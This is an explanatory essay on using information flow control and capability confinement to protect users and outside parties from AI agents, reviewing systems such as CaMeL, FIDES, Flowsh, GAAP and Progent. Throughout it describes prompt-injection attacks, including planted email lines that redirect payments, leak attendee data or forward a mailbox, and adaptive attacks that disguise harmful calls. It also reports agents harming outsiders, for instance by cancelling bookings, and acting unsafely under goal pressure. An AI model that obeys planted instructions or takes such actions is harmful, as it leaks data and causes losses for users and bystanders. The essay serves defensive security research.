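# Using information flow control to protect outside parties from AI agents

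## Agents, outside parties and information labels

Information flow control is a family of computer-security methods that attach labels to data, carry the labels along as software copies and combines the data, and block actions that would break a rule about the labels. The theory dates from the 1970s, and since 2024 researchers have applied it to AI agents, language models that work on a task by calling software tools in a loop. Most of this work protects an agent's users and their data against attackers. But agents also affect people who never chose to use them. Even without an attacker, an agent can mail a stranger's personal details to the wrong address or overload someone else's website with requests.

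### The agent loop and prompt injection

Suppose an office worker, Alex, tells an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. The agent's language model only produces text, so ordinary software around it has to open the mailbox. When the model produces text in a fixed format, this software recognises it as a *tool call*, a request to run a named function with particular arguments, such as "read the five latest emails". The software runs the function, appends the emails to the conversation and passes the whole conversation back to the model. The model may then produce another call, such as one to send Marco a reply it has written. The cycle ends when the model produces an answer for Alex instead of a tool call.

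This cycle is called the *agent loop*. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model only requests a tool call, and the application decides whether to run it. A check can therefore take place between the request and the call. The software that does the checking is usually called a *policy engine*. It is ordinary software, separate from the model, that allows a tool call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

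Some tools read (search, open a file) and others change things (send, pay, delete), but both kinds can have outside effects. Fetching a web page, for example, reveals the requested address to whoever runs the server, and that address can contain confidential data (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026, *Flowsh*).

The conversation sent to the model mixes Alex's instructions with text that other people wrote. An attacker can exploit this through *prompt injection*, planting text in material the agent will read so that the model follows it as an instruction. An email might tell the agent to ignore its earlier orders and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the EchoLeak case, in which a malicious document in a company email led to sensitive data being sent to an attacker's server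 without any action by the user. Developers train models to resist such text and filter it out where they can, but neither measure is guaranteed to work. Flow control appeals to security researchers because its checks work even when the model follows the planted text.

### Who counts as outside

The *user* is the person whose instructions the agent follows. The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and configures its controls. Alex is a user and Alex's employer is the operator; a freelancer who runs an agent on a laptop is both. An *outside party* is anyone the agent affects who is neither its user nor its operator. "Outside" means outside the deployment, so a colleague at the next desk can be an outside party, as can a supplier or a person mentioned in a document.

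Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, describe ordinary cases in which a coding agent's change alters a colleague's work or a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel. They add that the operator may have a complete technical record of what happened, while the affected person isn't notified and has no way to get it corrected. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a case where the parties have no personal relationship. A badly configured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. The company can see the traffic but cannot tell whose account is behind it.

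AI developers already recognise outside parties as a category. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. The guidance relies on the model's own judgement, whereas flow control would enforce at least some of these protections in software that the model cannot override.

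*Inward protection* shields the user and operator from attackers, while *outward protection* shields outside parties from the agent. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) suggests that success at one need not carry over to the other. The paper's safety system caught all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm, a benchmark of people using agents for crimes against third parties, but stopped only 4 of 27 attacks in AgentDojo, where injected text turns an agent against the organisation that deployed it. This gap is weaker evidence of a difference between the two directions than it appears, because a plain language-model classifier did about equally well on both benchmarks (62.7 and 59.3 per cent). Zhang and Jiang attribute the gap to hand-written rules that did not fit the second benchmark's tools, and flow control also relies on hand-written rules.

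A single email can raise both questions. In the running example of *Trident* (2026), a proposed design for securing agents, a manager forwards a caterer's email about a team event, and the user tells the agent to handle the requests in it and pay from the team account. An attacker has planted a line in the email giving new bank details. An undefended agent wires the money to the attacker and the employer bears the loss, so this is a failure of inward protection. In another planted line, the attacker asks for the attendee list with dietary and access needs. The undefended agent sends it, which harms colleagues who gave the agent no instructions.

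In a version of the example without an attacker, the caterer's email is genuine, and the user tells the agent to dispute the invoice by falsely claiming that half the food never arrived. The caterer loses money, but nobody has attacked the user, so only outward protection would have anything to stop.

### Labels, order and join

The labels go back to Denning's 1976 paper, *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Access controls at the time restricted who could open a file but not where its contents went afterwards, so a program allowed to read a secret could copy it into a file that anyone could open. To prevent this, Denning gave every piece of data a security class, now usually called a label, and fixed in advance which classes may flow into which. The notation A → B means that information of class A may flow into class B.

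Denning argued that this relation has to be a partial order. Information may always flow within its own class. If information may flow from class A to class B and from B to C, then it may flow from A to C, because otherwise two permitted copies in a row would have the effect of a forbidden one. If information may flow in both directions between two classes, there is no reason to keep them separate.

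Most interesting data has several origins, so the model also needs a way to combine classes. The *join* of A and B, written A ⊔ B, is the lowest class into which both may flow. Any class that may receive A and may also receive B may therefore receive A ⊔ B. Classes with such an order and such a join form a *lattice*. (Strictly, a lattice also has a mirror image of the join, which label tracking for agents does not need.) When software computes a result from inputs a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, the flow is secure only if

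class(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ class(aₙ) → class(b).

In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A report that combines someone's medical and financial data may go only into files whose class covers both kinds. Denning wrote that a practical system has to control access as well as flow to be secure.

Data in an agent usually carries two labels. A *confidentiality label* records who may read the data. In the simplest version, data is either public or secret, and public data may flow into secret data. An *integrity label* records who may have influenced the data, or just whether its source is trusted. Trusted data may flow into an untrusted document, but not the reverse. A *source* is a point where labelled data enters the system, such as an incoming email. A *sink* is a point where data takes effect through an action, such as sending a reply. *Ghost in the Agent*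 (2026) applies the terms source and sink to attacks on agents, with untrusted inputs as the sources and privileged tool calls as the sinks.

### Alex, Priya and Marco

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article from June 2026, works through the confidentiality rule on Alex's inbox. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco has also written; he is curious about the figures but has no right to see them yet. The label on each email is the set of people who may read it, {Alex, Priya} for the first and {Alex, Marco} for the second. A smaller set of readers means a more secret document, so the join of two reader sets is their intersection. Only people who could read both originals may read something derived from both:

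{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent reads both emails and drafts a reply to Marco. Marco is not in the resulting set, so the policy engine requires a person to review the reply before it is sent. If Priya had copied Marco on the sales email, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply without review.

The risk here is that the model will be too helpful, since nobody in the example is an attacker. The policy engine labels a reply by what the model had in its context when writing it, not by whether the draft contains sales figures. Even a reply that only tells Marco to ask again on Friday gets the same label, because the context included Priya's email. The rule will therefore hold up some harmless messages, but its guarantee does not depend on anyone's reading of the draft. It also protects Priya, who is neither the user nor the operator,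 by keeping her figures where she sent them. To that extent the rule already gives outward protection, although its purpose in the article is to stop the agent leaking business data.

Integrity labels combine in the opposite way. If the label is the set of people who may have written the data, the join is the union, since anyone who could influence one input could influence the result. Alex's request starts with the label {Alex}. After the agent has read both emails, anything it does has the label {Alex, Priya, Marco}. If only Alex may decide on payments, the policy engine would then block any payment the agent proposed, whether or not Marco's email contained an injected instruction.

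Costa and colleagues use the two labels for two basic checks at the sink. A consequential action may go ahead only if everything that influenced it is trusted, and data may leave only if every recipient is in the data's reader set.

### Deliberate exceptions

Few organisations could work under these checks without exceptions. Sabelfeld and Sands give two examples in *Declassification*: releasing the average salary from a table of secret salaries, and telling a stranger at a login page that a password guess was wrong. Both deliberately reveal something about a secret. This is declassification, which lets more people read data than its label allows. Endorsement is the counterpart for integrity, and lets an agent rely on data from a less trusted source.

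*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows how endorsement can reduce the number of approvals a user has to give. In its example, a harmless but untrusted email lists ten tasks, each of which needs a consequential tool call. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. The paper does not offer the same shortcut for declassification, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

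Exceptions are also where a sound system can go wrong, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies them as the part a reviewer must examine. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may log up to four digits of a credit card number at each purchase. If the rule does not specify who picks the digits, an attacker can ask for different ones each time and collect the whole number. A rule for releasing data therefore has to cover both what is released and who decides. This matters even more with other people's data, because the person who clicks "approve" may not be the person the data is about.

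### The usual threat model

A threat model states which parts of a system the designers assume to be safe and what an attacker can do to the rest. The threat model for flow control in agents is fairly settled. Costa and colleagues trust the user's messages, the model and the agent's configuration, including the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Their attacker can tamper with outside data that the tools fetch and can observe the effects of some tool calls. Kolluri and colleagues likewise trust the user, the planning model and the tools, and they attribute the same assumptions to earlier designs such as FIDES and CaMeL. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) calls the agent in this threat model "honest but vulnerable".

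The assumptions are reasonable for inward protection, because users rarely try to harm themselves. But in *Trident*, "trusted" means only that no attacker can influence a value, and acting on a trusted value may still harm other people. The instruction from the user who wants the caterer's invoice halved has the highest integrity label in the system, so an action based on that instruction alone will pass the integrity check.

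Some policies also waive the confidentiality check when nothing untrusted influenced the decision, so data can go to people outside its reader set. This is called *robust declassification*, and Costa and colleagues justify it by arguing that such a release can be presumed intentional. A sample rule in Microsoft's article allows a message to a chat channel if the context is trusted, whoever is in the channel. But the presumed intention is the user's. Suppose the operator labels Priya's email as trusted and Alex tells the agent to post her figures to a channel that Marco reads. The rule allows the message without giving Priya a say.

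The model is hard to trust for a different reason. Costa and colleagues note that models misread users and make needless tool calls even when all the data is trusted. Kim, Trampert and colleagues add goal pressure, in which the push to complete a task leads an agent to act unsafely with no adversary present. A mistake that the model makes in a trusted context still gets a trusted label.

This second weakness seems easier to repair. *Trident* trusts the user but none of its three models, and its proofs cover only the software that checks the models' output, so its rules hold however badly a model behaves. The design can enforce only the rules it is given, which come from the operator's administrator and the user's request. The usual threat model includes outside parties as possible threats, treating the caterer as a source of untrusted text and Marco as someone to keep secrets from.

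The question is therefore which interests of outside parties we can write as rules about where data comes from, which tools an agent may call and which destinations it may reach, and which harms no such rule can catch. Ordinary software would enforce these rules even when the harm starts with the user, the operator or the model.

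## Taint tracking: following data through an agent

*Taint tracking* means copying labels from inputs to everything derived from them while a system runs. In ordinary software, a tracker can do this precisely. When a program copies a phone number from one variable to another, the tracker can identify the memory location the number came from and copy its label too. This precision isn't possible with a language model, which generates a reply from a whole conversation, because an outside observer can't reliably tell which parts of the conversation influenced the reply.

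The safe assumption is that everything the agent has read influenced its output, which is why its reply to Marco in the earlier example carried the labels of both emails. Costa and colleagues describe the simplest tracker of this kind, which keeps a single label for the whole conversation. That label can only become more restrictive, so once the agent reads one untrusted web page, every later action in the task is untrusted.

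This caution leads to *over-tainting*, in which data carries restrictions from inputs that had no effect on it. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. An unprotected agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 98.8 per cent of the banking tasks and 93.3 per cent of the tasks in Slack, a workplace chat service. With whole-conversation labels and policy checks, those figures fell to 37.5 and 20 per cent. Nobody was attacking the agent in these runs, so the checks were stopping legitimate work.

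Estimating more narrowly what influenced a reply can reduce over-tainting. As Costa and colleagues summarise it, a 2024 method by Siddiqui and colleagues looks for a subset of the messages that yields a comparable reply, then generates the reply again from that subset, so the reply needs only the subset's labels. Most of the systems below instead keep the troublesome text away from the model that plans the work.

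### Planning before reading

Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed the *Dual LLM pattern* in 2023. One model plans the task and can call tools. A second, *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, and the planning model receives only the names.

Suppose Alex asks an agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planner fetches the emails into a variable, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the result without reading it. If an email contains an instruction to forward Alex's mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot forward anything. It can still write a bad summary, for instance if an email contains an instruction to leave the summary empty.

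CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) takes the idea further. A model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside data, so text planted in that data cannot add a step to the program. A custom interpreter then runs the program. It tags each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it, and checks this record whenever the value reaches a tool call. The paper calls the record a "capability", though security engineers normally use that word for a grant of access to a resource.

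*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, against 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens (the units of text in which model use is priced) as the undefended agent. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) later tested CaMeL with GPT-5 and without attacks. CaMeL completed 71.0 per cent of tasks when it could rewrite a failed program up to ten times and 64.6 per cent when it had only one try, against 80.1 per cent for an undefended agent. The single try may be more realistic, because a program that crashes after sending an email may send it again on the next run.

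Having the model plan in advance also rules out some ordinary requests. Stanley and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the task written in a file. CaMeL runs one program per request, but the model can't write this program until the agent has read the file.

The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes attacks that only produce text, such as a poisoned document that leads to a misleading summary. These attacks can seriously harm outsiders. If a planted sentence makes an agent falsely report that a supplier missed a deadline, the supplier may lose the contract even if every tool call is what the user asked for.

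Debenedetti and colleagues also show that CaMeL has *side channels*, which let an observer learn a secret from how a system behaves instead of from the data it sends. They demonstrate two, and in one the attacker triggers an error that reveals information.

### FIDES step by step

FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also puts text into variables, but only when reading the text would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The planner can read everything else, so it usually has more information than a planner in the Dual LLM pattern.

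Suppose Alex asks the agent to read the three latest emails and to create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting.

1. The planner calls the email tool, which returns the emails with a label on each field. The body of each email is untrusted.
2. FIDES compares these labels with the conversation's label. Showing the bodies would make the conversation untrusted, so FIDES stores them and gives the planner a variable name.
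3. The planner asks a quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request, and specifies that the answer must be yes or no. The software that runs the model can enforce this by preventing it from producing anything else.
4. The planner opens the variable that holds the answer. Its context now contains one bit of untrusted information.
5. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable, which the planner does not open.
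6. The planner requests a calendar event using that variable. FIDES fills in the stored values with their labels, applies its policies and, if they allow it, runs the tool.

Strictly, the conversation becomes untrusted at the fourth step. FIDES deals with this by adding a type to each label and ordering the types by how much information they can hold, from a yes-or-no answer to a choice from a fixed list to free text. A policy may accept an untrusted yes or no as the basis for an action, because an attacker who controls it can only flip the answer. Free text from the same email could contain new instructions, so the policy rejects it. Accepting the untrusted answer is a form of endorsement, and the operator has to decide how much to let through. A planner that makes many yes-or-no queries can let in a lot of untrusted information one bit at a time, much as the shop in Sabelfeld and Sands's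 example revealed a card number a few digits at a time.

FIDES applies the two checks introduced earlier, one on consequential actions and one on data that leaves. In symbols, let a tool call have label ℓ_f, which reflects the context in which the model chose it, and let its arguments have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. A consequential call may run only if the integrity part of

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

is "trusted". Data may leave only if R ⊆ S, where R is the set of people who will receive an argument and S the set of people who may read it.

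The confidentiality rule limits the damage from prompt injection, though it does not stop the injection by itself. A hijacked agent can send data only to people who already had a right to it. The rule on consequential actions is often too strict, so Costa and colleagues allow variants. When an agent sends a message, for example, an operator can require that the choice of tool and the recipient come from a trusted context while letting the text depend on an untrusted web search.

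In the calendar example, the relaxed rule lets whoever wrote the untrusted email decide who gets an invitation, because the participants' names came from that email. Requiring trusted arguments would protect the people named from unwanted invitations, but the agent could then no longer do the task.

### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

The strongest guarantee a flow-control system can offer is *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. A system has this property if any two runs whose starting states differ only in their secrets look the same to an outside observer, who therefore learns nothing about the secrets.

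Agents easily violate noninterference. Suppose Alex asks an agent to read a confidential file and, if it mentions a merger, to look up takeover law on a public website. The agent's request to the website contains nothing from the file, but the agent sends it only if the file mentions a merger. Anyone who knows what Alex asked for and can see the website's traffic therefore learns whether it does. Costa and colleagues argue that to enforce noninterference, an operator would essentially have to forbid every publicly visible action once the agent may have read anything secret.

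FIDES aims for a weaker property, *explicit secrecy*. Take the steps that the agent actually took, and let g be the function that describes what those steps do to stored data. Write d₁ =_L d₂ when two data stores agree on everything public. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if, for the actual starting store d₁ and every store d₂ with d₁ =_L d₂,

g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

Explicit secrecy requires that the same steps with different secrets would have produced the same public data. It doesn't require that the agent would have taken the same steps. Copying the merger file into a public message therefore violates explicit secrecy, but the visit to the website does not. The definition also doesn't cover information revealed through channels such as timing and the length of network packets. The design of TaintDroid, a 2010 tracker for Android phones, involved the same trade-off.

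The choice seems reasonable for business documents, where most of the value is in the text. It helps least when the secret is a single fact about a person, such as whether a colleague has applied for another job, because one visible action can reveal it.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues paired each AgentDojo task with every attack available in its setting and averaged their results over five runs. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 attacks. FIDES still carried out 21, because its planner could open an untrusted variable and continue as usual. With the checks on, no attack succeeded.

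The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| One label for the conversation, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES's average completion rate across the four settings was about eight percentage points higher than the simple tracker's. It did worse on travel, where the simple tracker caused no drop in completion because the policies let most travel tools run on untrusted data. GPT-4o also had trouble using variables correctly. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES's completion rate on travel rose from 41 to 68 per cent, and its average lead over the simple tracker grew to 16 points. Both models are old, and the drop would probably be smaller with newer ones.

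Some of the remaining failures are intended. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is designed to prevent. Other results depended on luck. In one task, the user wanted a password changed if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The planner could see the amounts but not the descriptions, which were stored in variables. It decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The rules allowed this because the planner had read only trusted data.

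The figure of zero attacks depends on two choices. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real operator has no list of attacks to label from. They also excluded some cases that the benchmark had scored as successful attacks. In some of these, planted text had caused the agent to send a Slack message that contained no link and leaked nothing, which the policy allows. Excluding them is defensible in a test of whether FIDES enforces its policy, but the count then omits the people who received these attacker-prompted messages.

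### Shell commands and the cost of approvals

Many agents now work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. This makes data harder to track, because the text of a command may reveal little about its effects. A short command can download a script from a website and run it, and the script can do almost anything.

Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues presented in November 2026, observes what a command does instead of predicting it. It runs each command in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and monitors every route out. One monitor records every file the command opens, and a proxy records every server it contacts. The command's label is the join of the labels on the agent's context, the command's arguments, and those files and servers.

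Flowsh keeps changes to files in a temporary layer until the command ends, so it can discard them if they break a rule. Nobody can recall a network request after the server has received it, so the proxy checks each request before sending it. Flowsh also stores labels with the files, so if one agent saves untrusted text to a file, the label is still there when another agent opens it days later.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent for research related to a confidential design document. One of the PDFs the agent downloads contains an instruction to install a comparison tool that an attacker wrote. Flowsh lets the agent search, download and read without interruption. It asks the user only about installing and running the tool, warning that this could overwrite protected files and leak confidential data.

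Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox, running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and research tasks and on the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Each system had to ask for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. On the office and research tasks, Flowsh asked 1.2 times per completed task, and the sandbox asked 5.8 times as often. Flowsh completed 88.2 per cent of runs, compared with 96.1 per cent for the sandbox. On Terminal-Bench, Flowsh asked 0.4 times per completed task, and the sandbox asked 22.5 times as often. Flowsh completed 67.8 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for the sandbox.

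The ideal approver in these runs rejected every request that an attack had influenced and granted all others. Real users are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approve about 93 per cent of permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. Fewer and more informative prompts should help, but the paper does not establish whether they lead to better decisions.

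The paper tests security with 19 attack cases. It assumes that once planted text reaches the main model, the attacker fully controls that model's output, so the results don't depend on the model's own resistance to manipulation. With nobody available to approve anything, Flowsh blocked all 40 attack runs in which the text reached a model, while the permissive sandbox blocked none.

Without an approver, completion fell to 58.8 per cent on the office and research tasks and to 61.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench. The agent completed all 18 office and research runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Over-tainting probably explains part of the drop. Flowsh counts a file as read if a command merely opens it. If a command writes a public file and then opens a confidential one, the public file becomes confidential too. Everything from one server gets the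 same label, even on a site such as GitHub, which hosts the work of millions of people.

The policy in these tests also had a gap that matters for outsiders. It included the robust declassification rule described earlier, so it can let through a leak caused by the model's own mistake in a trusted context. Kim and colleagues note that an operator can delete the rule to catch such leaks, which would mean more approval requests, but they did not test the policy without it.

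### Private data across tasks

Labels often disappear when a task ends. An agent may give an airline a passport number on Monday, fetch a booking confirmation from the same airline on Thursday, and forward the confirmation to a hotel. If the confirmation contains the passport number, a tracker that kept no labels from Monday will miss it.

Stanley and colleagues built GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) to catch such cases. It keeps the user's private details in a database, and requests refer to them only by name, as in "given my age". The model writes a program for the task, and GAAP analyses the program to see which private details could reach which outside parties. If the user has not yet decided whether a particular detail may go to a particular party, GAAP prompts the user and stores the answer.

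GAAP also logs every disclosure. When the airline returns data, GAAP treats it as possibly containing anything the agent has sent the airline. Annotations for each service can narrow the possibilities, for example by specifying that an airline never sends a password back.

GAAP treats both the model and the company that runs it as untrusted, so sending private data to the model also requires permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes the more general point that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to a hosted service for processing.

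Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP with GPT-5 on 20 tasks and three attacks. In the first, an attacker planted an instruction to add the user's US Social Security number to every tool call. The attack succeeded in 75 per cent of tasks when the agent was undefended and 15 per cent when a second model reviewed the agent's calls. In another, the planted instruction was to use the Social Security number in place of any phone number. This attack was possible in only two of the tasks, but the reviewing model missed it every time. GAAP blocked all three attacks wherever they were possible.

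GAAP completed 76 per cent of the tasks, compared with 81 per cent for the undefended agent. The 20 tasks required 55 permissions, which GAAP grouped into 39 interruptions. This number should fall with use because GAAP stores the answers; erasing them after each task raised the number of interruptions to 58. GAAP does not protect integrity, so planted text can still change what an agent does as long as the agent discloses no private data.

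### Auditing an agent afterwards

NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, examines the record of a finished run and tries to identify which outside sources influenced which actions. It does not block any actions. Because it does not have to decide before the agent acts, it can examine content instead of assuming that every source influenced every action.

NeuroTaint first searches the action for exact copies of text from the source, then for partial copies and passages with similar meaning. If it finds none, it asks a model whether the agent would still have taken the action had the source contained something neutral. This can catch a web page that redirects an agent to a different tool, even when none of the page's words appear in the call. NeuroTaint also saves its records between sessions, so it can trace a report back to a note the agent stored days before.

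The paper compares NeuroTaint with FIDES on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of them, untrusted material influences the action. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these flows and raised 16 false alarms, while FIDES missed 92 and raised 106. NeuroTaint's F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error and has a maximum of 1, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

The false alarms are believable because FIDES assumes influence wherever influence was possible. An auditor that checks for actual influence will therefore find many of FIDES's warnings unnecessary, and these false alarms directly measure over-tainting.

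FIDES's 92 misses seem to result more from how the researchers set up the comparison than from a weakness in FIDES, although FIDES does lose track of data between sessions. In the design that Costa and colleagues describe, an action chosen after the model has read an untrusted page carries an untrusted label, whether or not it repeats the page's words. The version of FIDES in this comparison missed many such cases. It also raised no alarm on four of the 20 frameworks, which account for 40 of the misses. The researchers also wrote the scenarios themselves, with NeuroTaint's three kinds of flow in mind.

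An audit comes too late to prevent harm, but it could help someone who has already suffered it. If an agent cancels a stranger's booking, a record showing which message led to the cancellation would be useful evidence. But the operator holds that record, and the design gives the stranger no access to it.

### Attackers who know the defence

Narisetty and colleagues warn against relying on fixed lists of attacks. Researchers had published many defences that train a model to resist planted instructions or filter them out, often reporting attack success close to zero. Another team then designed attacks for twelve of these defences and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

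Systems that check actions outside the model have been tested this way much less. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran such a test on Progent, which checks tool calls against written rules. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. Attacks aimed at Progent disguised the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, and succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the disguise may have made the planted text less persuasive to the agent, so the low figure could reflect a weak attack.

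Progent does not track labels, so the result provides little direct evidence about taint tracking. Flowsh's test is more relevant because it gave the attacker complete control of the model. But the test did not let the attacker tamper with labels or deceive the person who approves requests, and a determined attacker would probably try both.

Labels are only as reliable as the software that assigns them. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the text gets the user's own trusted label. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. According to Microsoft, GitHub, which hosts software projects, now labels files and discussions for agents. Those from public projects are labeled public and untrusted, and those from private projects are labeled private and trusted. This stops a stranger from using a post in a public project to extract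 a company's private code, but it also means that anything a colleague writes in a private project counts as trusted.

### Whose interests the labels represent

Each system's labels record particular facts, and its tests count particular events as failures.

| System | What the labels record | What the tests count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Where a value came from and who may read it | Planted text makes the agent pursue an attacker's goal |
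| FIDES | Whether data is trusted and who may read it | The same, on the same benchmark |
| Flowsh | Whether a command's inputs were trusted and who may read them | An attacker changes the user's protected files or obtains confidential data |
| GAAP | Which of the user's private items a value may contain | The user's private data reaches a party the user has not approved |
| NeuroTaint | Which outside source may have influenced an action | The audit misses a real influence or reports a false one |

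Some of these labels protect outsiders. FIDES labels an email as readable only by its sender and recipients, which protects senders such as Priya. Several of Flowsh's attack cases involve emails and team messages that other people presumably wrote, so blocking those attacks protects the writers as well as the user.

In GAAP, all permissions come from the user. If a user's files include a friend's medical history, GAAP prompts the user for permission to send it, and the friend has no say. One of NeuroTaint's examples also involves an outsider, a cancer patient whose treatment an agent describes in a research memo because of a planted instruction. NeuroTaint traces the memo to the web page that contained the instruction, because the page is the untrusted source. The label contains no information about the patient or about who may read the patient's notes.

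None of the tests includes an agent that harms an outsider by doing what its user asked. Both FIDES policies would allow every query from the price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service, because the instruction comes from a trusted user and the queries reveal nothing secret.

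## Capability confinement: limiting what an agent can call

An operator could have stopped the price-monitoring agent from overwhelming another company's service by giving the agent no way to query that service. This approach, called *capability confinement*, does not require tracking any data. A *capability* is a grant that names a resource and authorises particular operations on it, such as adding drafts to Alex's mailbox. Under the principle of *least authority*, an operator gives an agent only the capabilities its task needs.

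An *access list* instead belongs to the resource and records who may use it. A program asks for the resource by name, and the system checks whether that program, or the person it runs for, is on the list. An agent that logs in as Alex is therefore on every list that Alex is on, whatever the task.

Capabilities limit which actions an agent can take, while taint labels limit which data may influence those actions. An agent without the capability to send email can't send any, even if everything it has read is trusted. If it is given that capability, it may still put the wrong data in a message.

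### The confused deputy

The classic argument for combining a resource's name with the authority to use it comes from an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described it in 1988. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

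The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to indicate which it was using. An access list doesn't fix this, because the compiler has to be on the list for the statistics file. A user could still name that file for the debugging output and destroy the statistics. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for it, so they couldn't make the compiler overwrite it by typing its name.

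An agent that runs with Alex's credentials is a deputy of the same kind. It uses Alex's authority while acting on text that anyone may have written, so an attacker with no access to Alex's bank account can still tell the agent whom to pay.

Hardy's case is closer to outward protection than most work on agents, because the user's instruction caused the harm and someone else suffered it. But capabilities prevent such harm only when the user lacks the authority to cause it. Alex is entitled to email the caterer, so an agent with Alex's permission to send email can send the false complaint about the invoice.

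### Whom confinement first protected

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The aim was to stop the program from passing the data to the program's owner. The program could store the data until its owner next ran it, write the data to a file, or encode the data in the bill. It could also vary its use of the computer in a pattern that another program could detect.

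Lampson's simplest rule forbids a confined program from calling any other program, which is secure but impractical. A looser rule allows such calls if the other program is either trusted or also confined. Some channels, such as the bill for using the program, have to stay open, so the customer must control what the program puts into them.

The looser rule has a close relative in systems where agents delegate work to each other. In the design that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe, a capability carries a number of permitted calls b, an expiry time e and a number of further delegations d. An agent can pass on the same action on the same resource, but only with

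b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

Handing a task to another agent therefore never creates new authority.

Lampson's rules protect the customer. In the note, he mentions that the program may also need protection from the customer, but sets that problem aside. He doesn't consider people who appear in the customer's data, and his rule about the bill lets the customer control what information leaves, so it does little to protect someone the customer wants to harm.

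### Rules that can only tighten

Most recent systems use a policy engine to check each call an agent makes against a description of the calls it may make. They don't give the model a capability in Hardy's sense.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls with rules about tool names and arguments. A rule might allow Slack messages, but only to one recipient. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

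In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary to Slack, so the model proposes rules for those tools. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model follows this instruction, it will also propose a rule that allows the forwarding.

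Both proposals add permissions, and Progent doesn't try to tell the legitimate one from the malicious one. It refers both to an approver, who may be a person or a preset rule. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which a logic solver can check mechanically.

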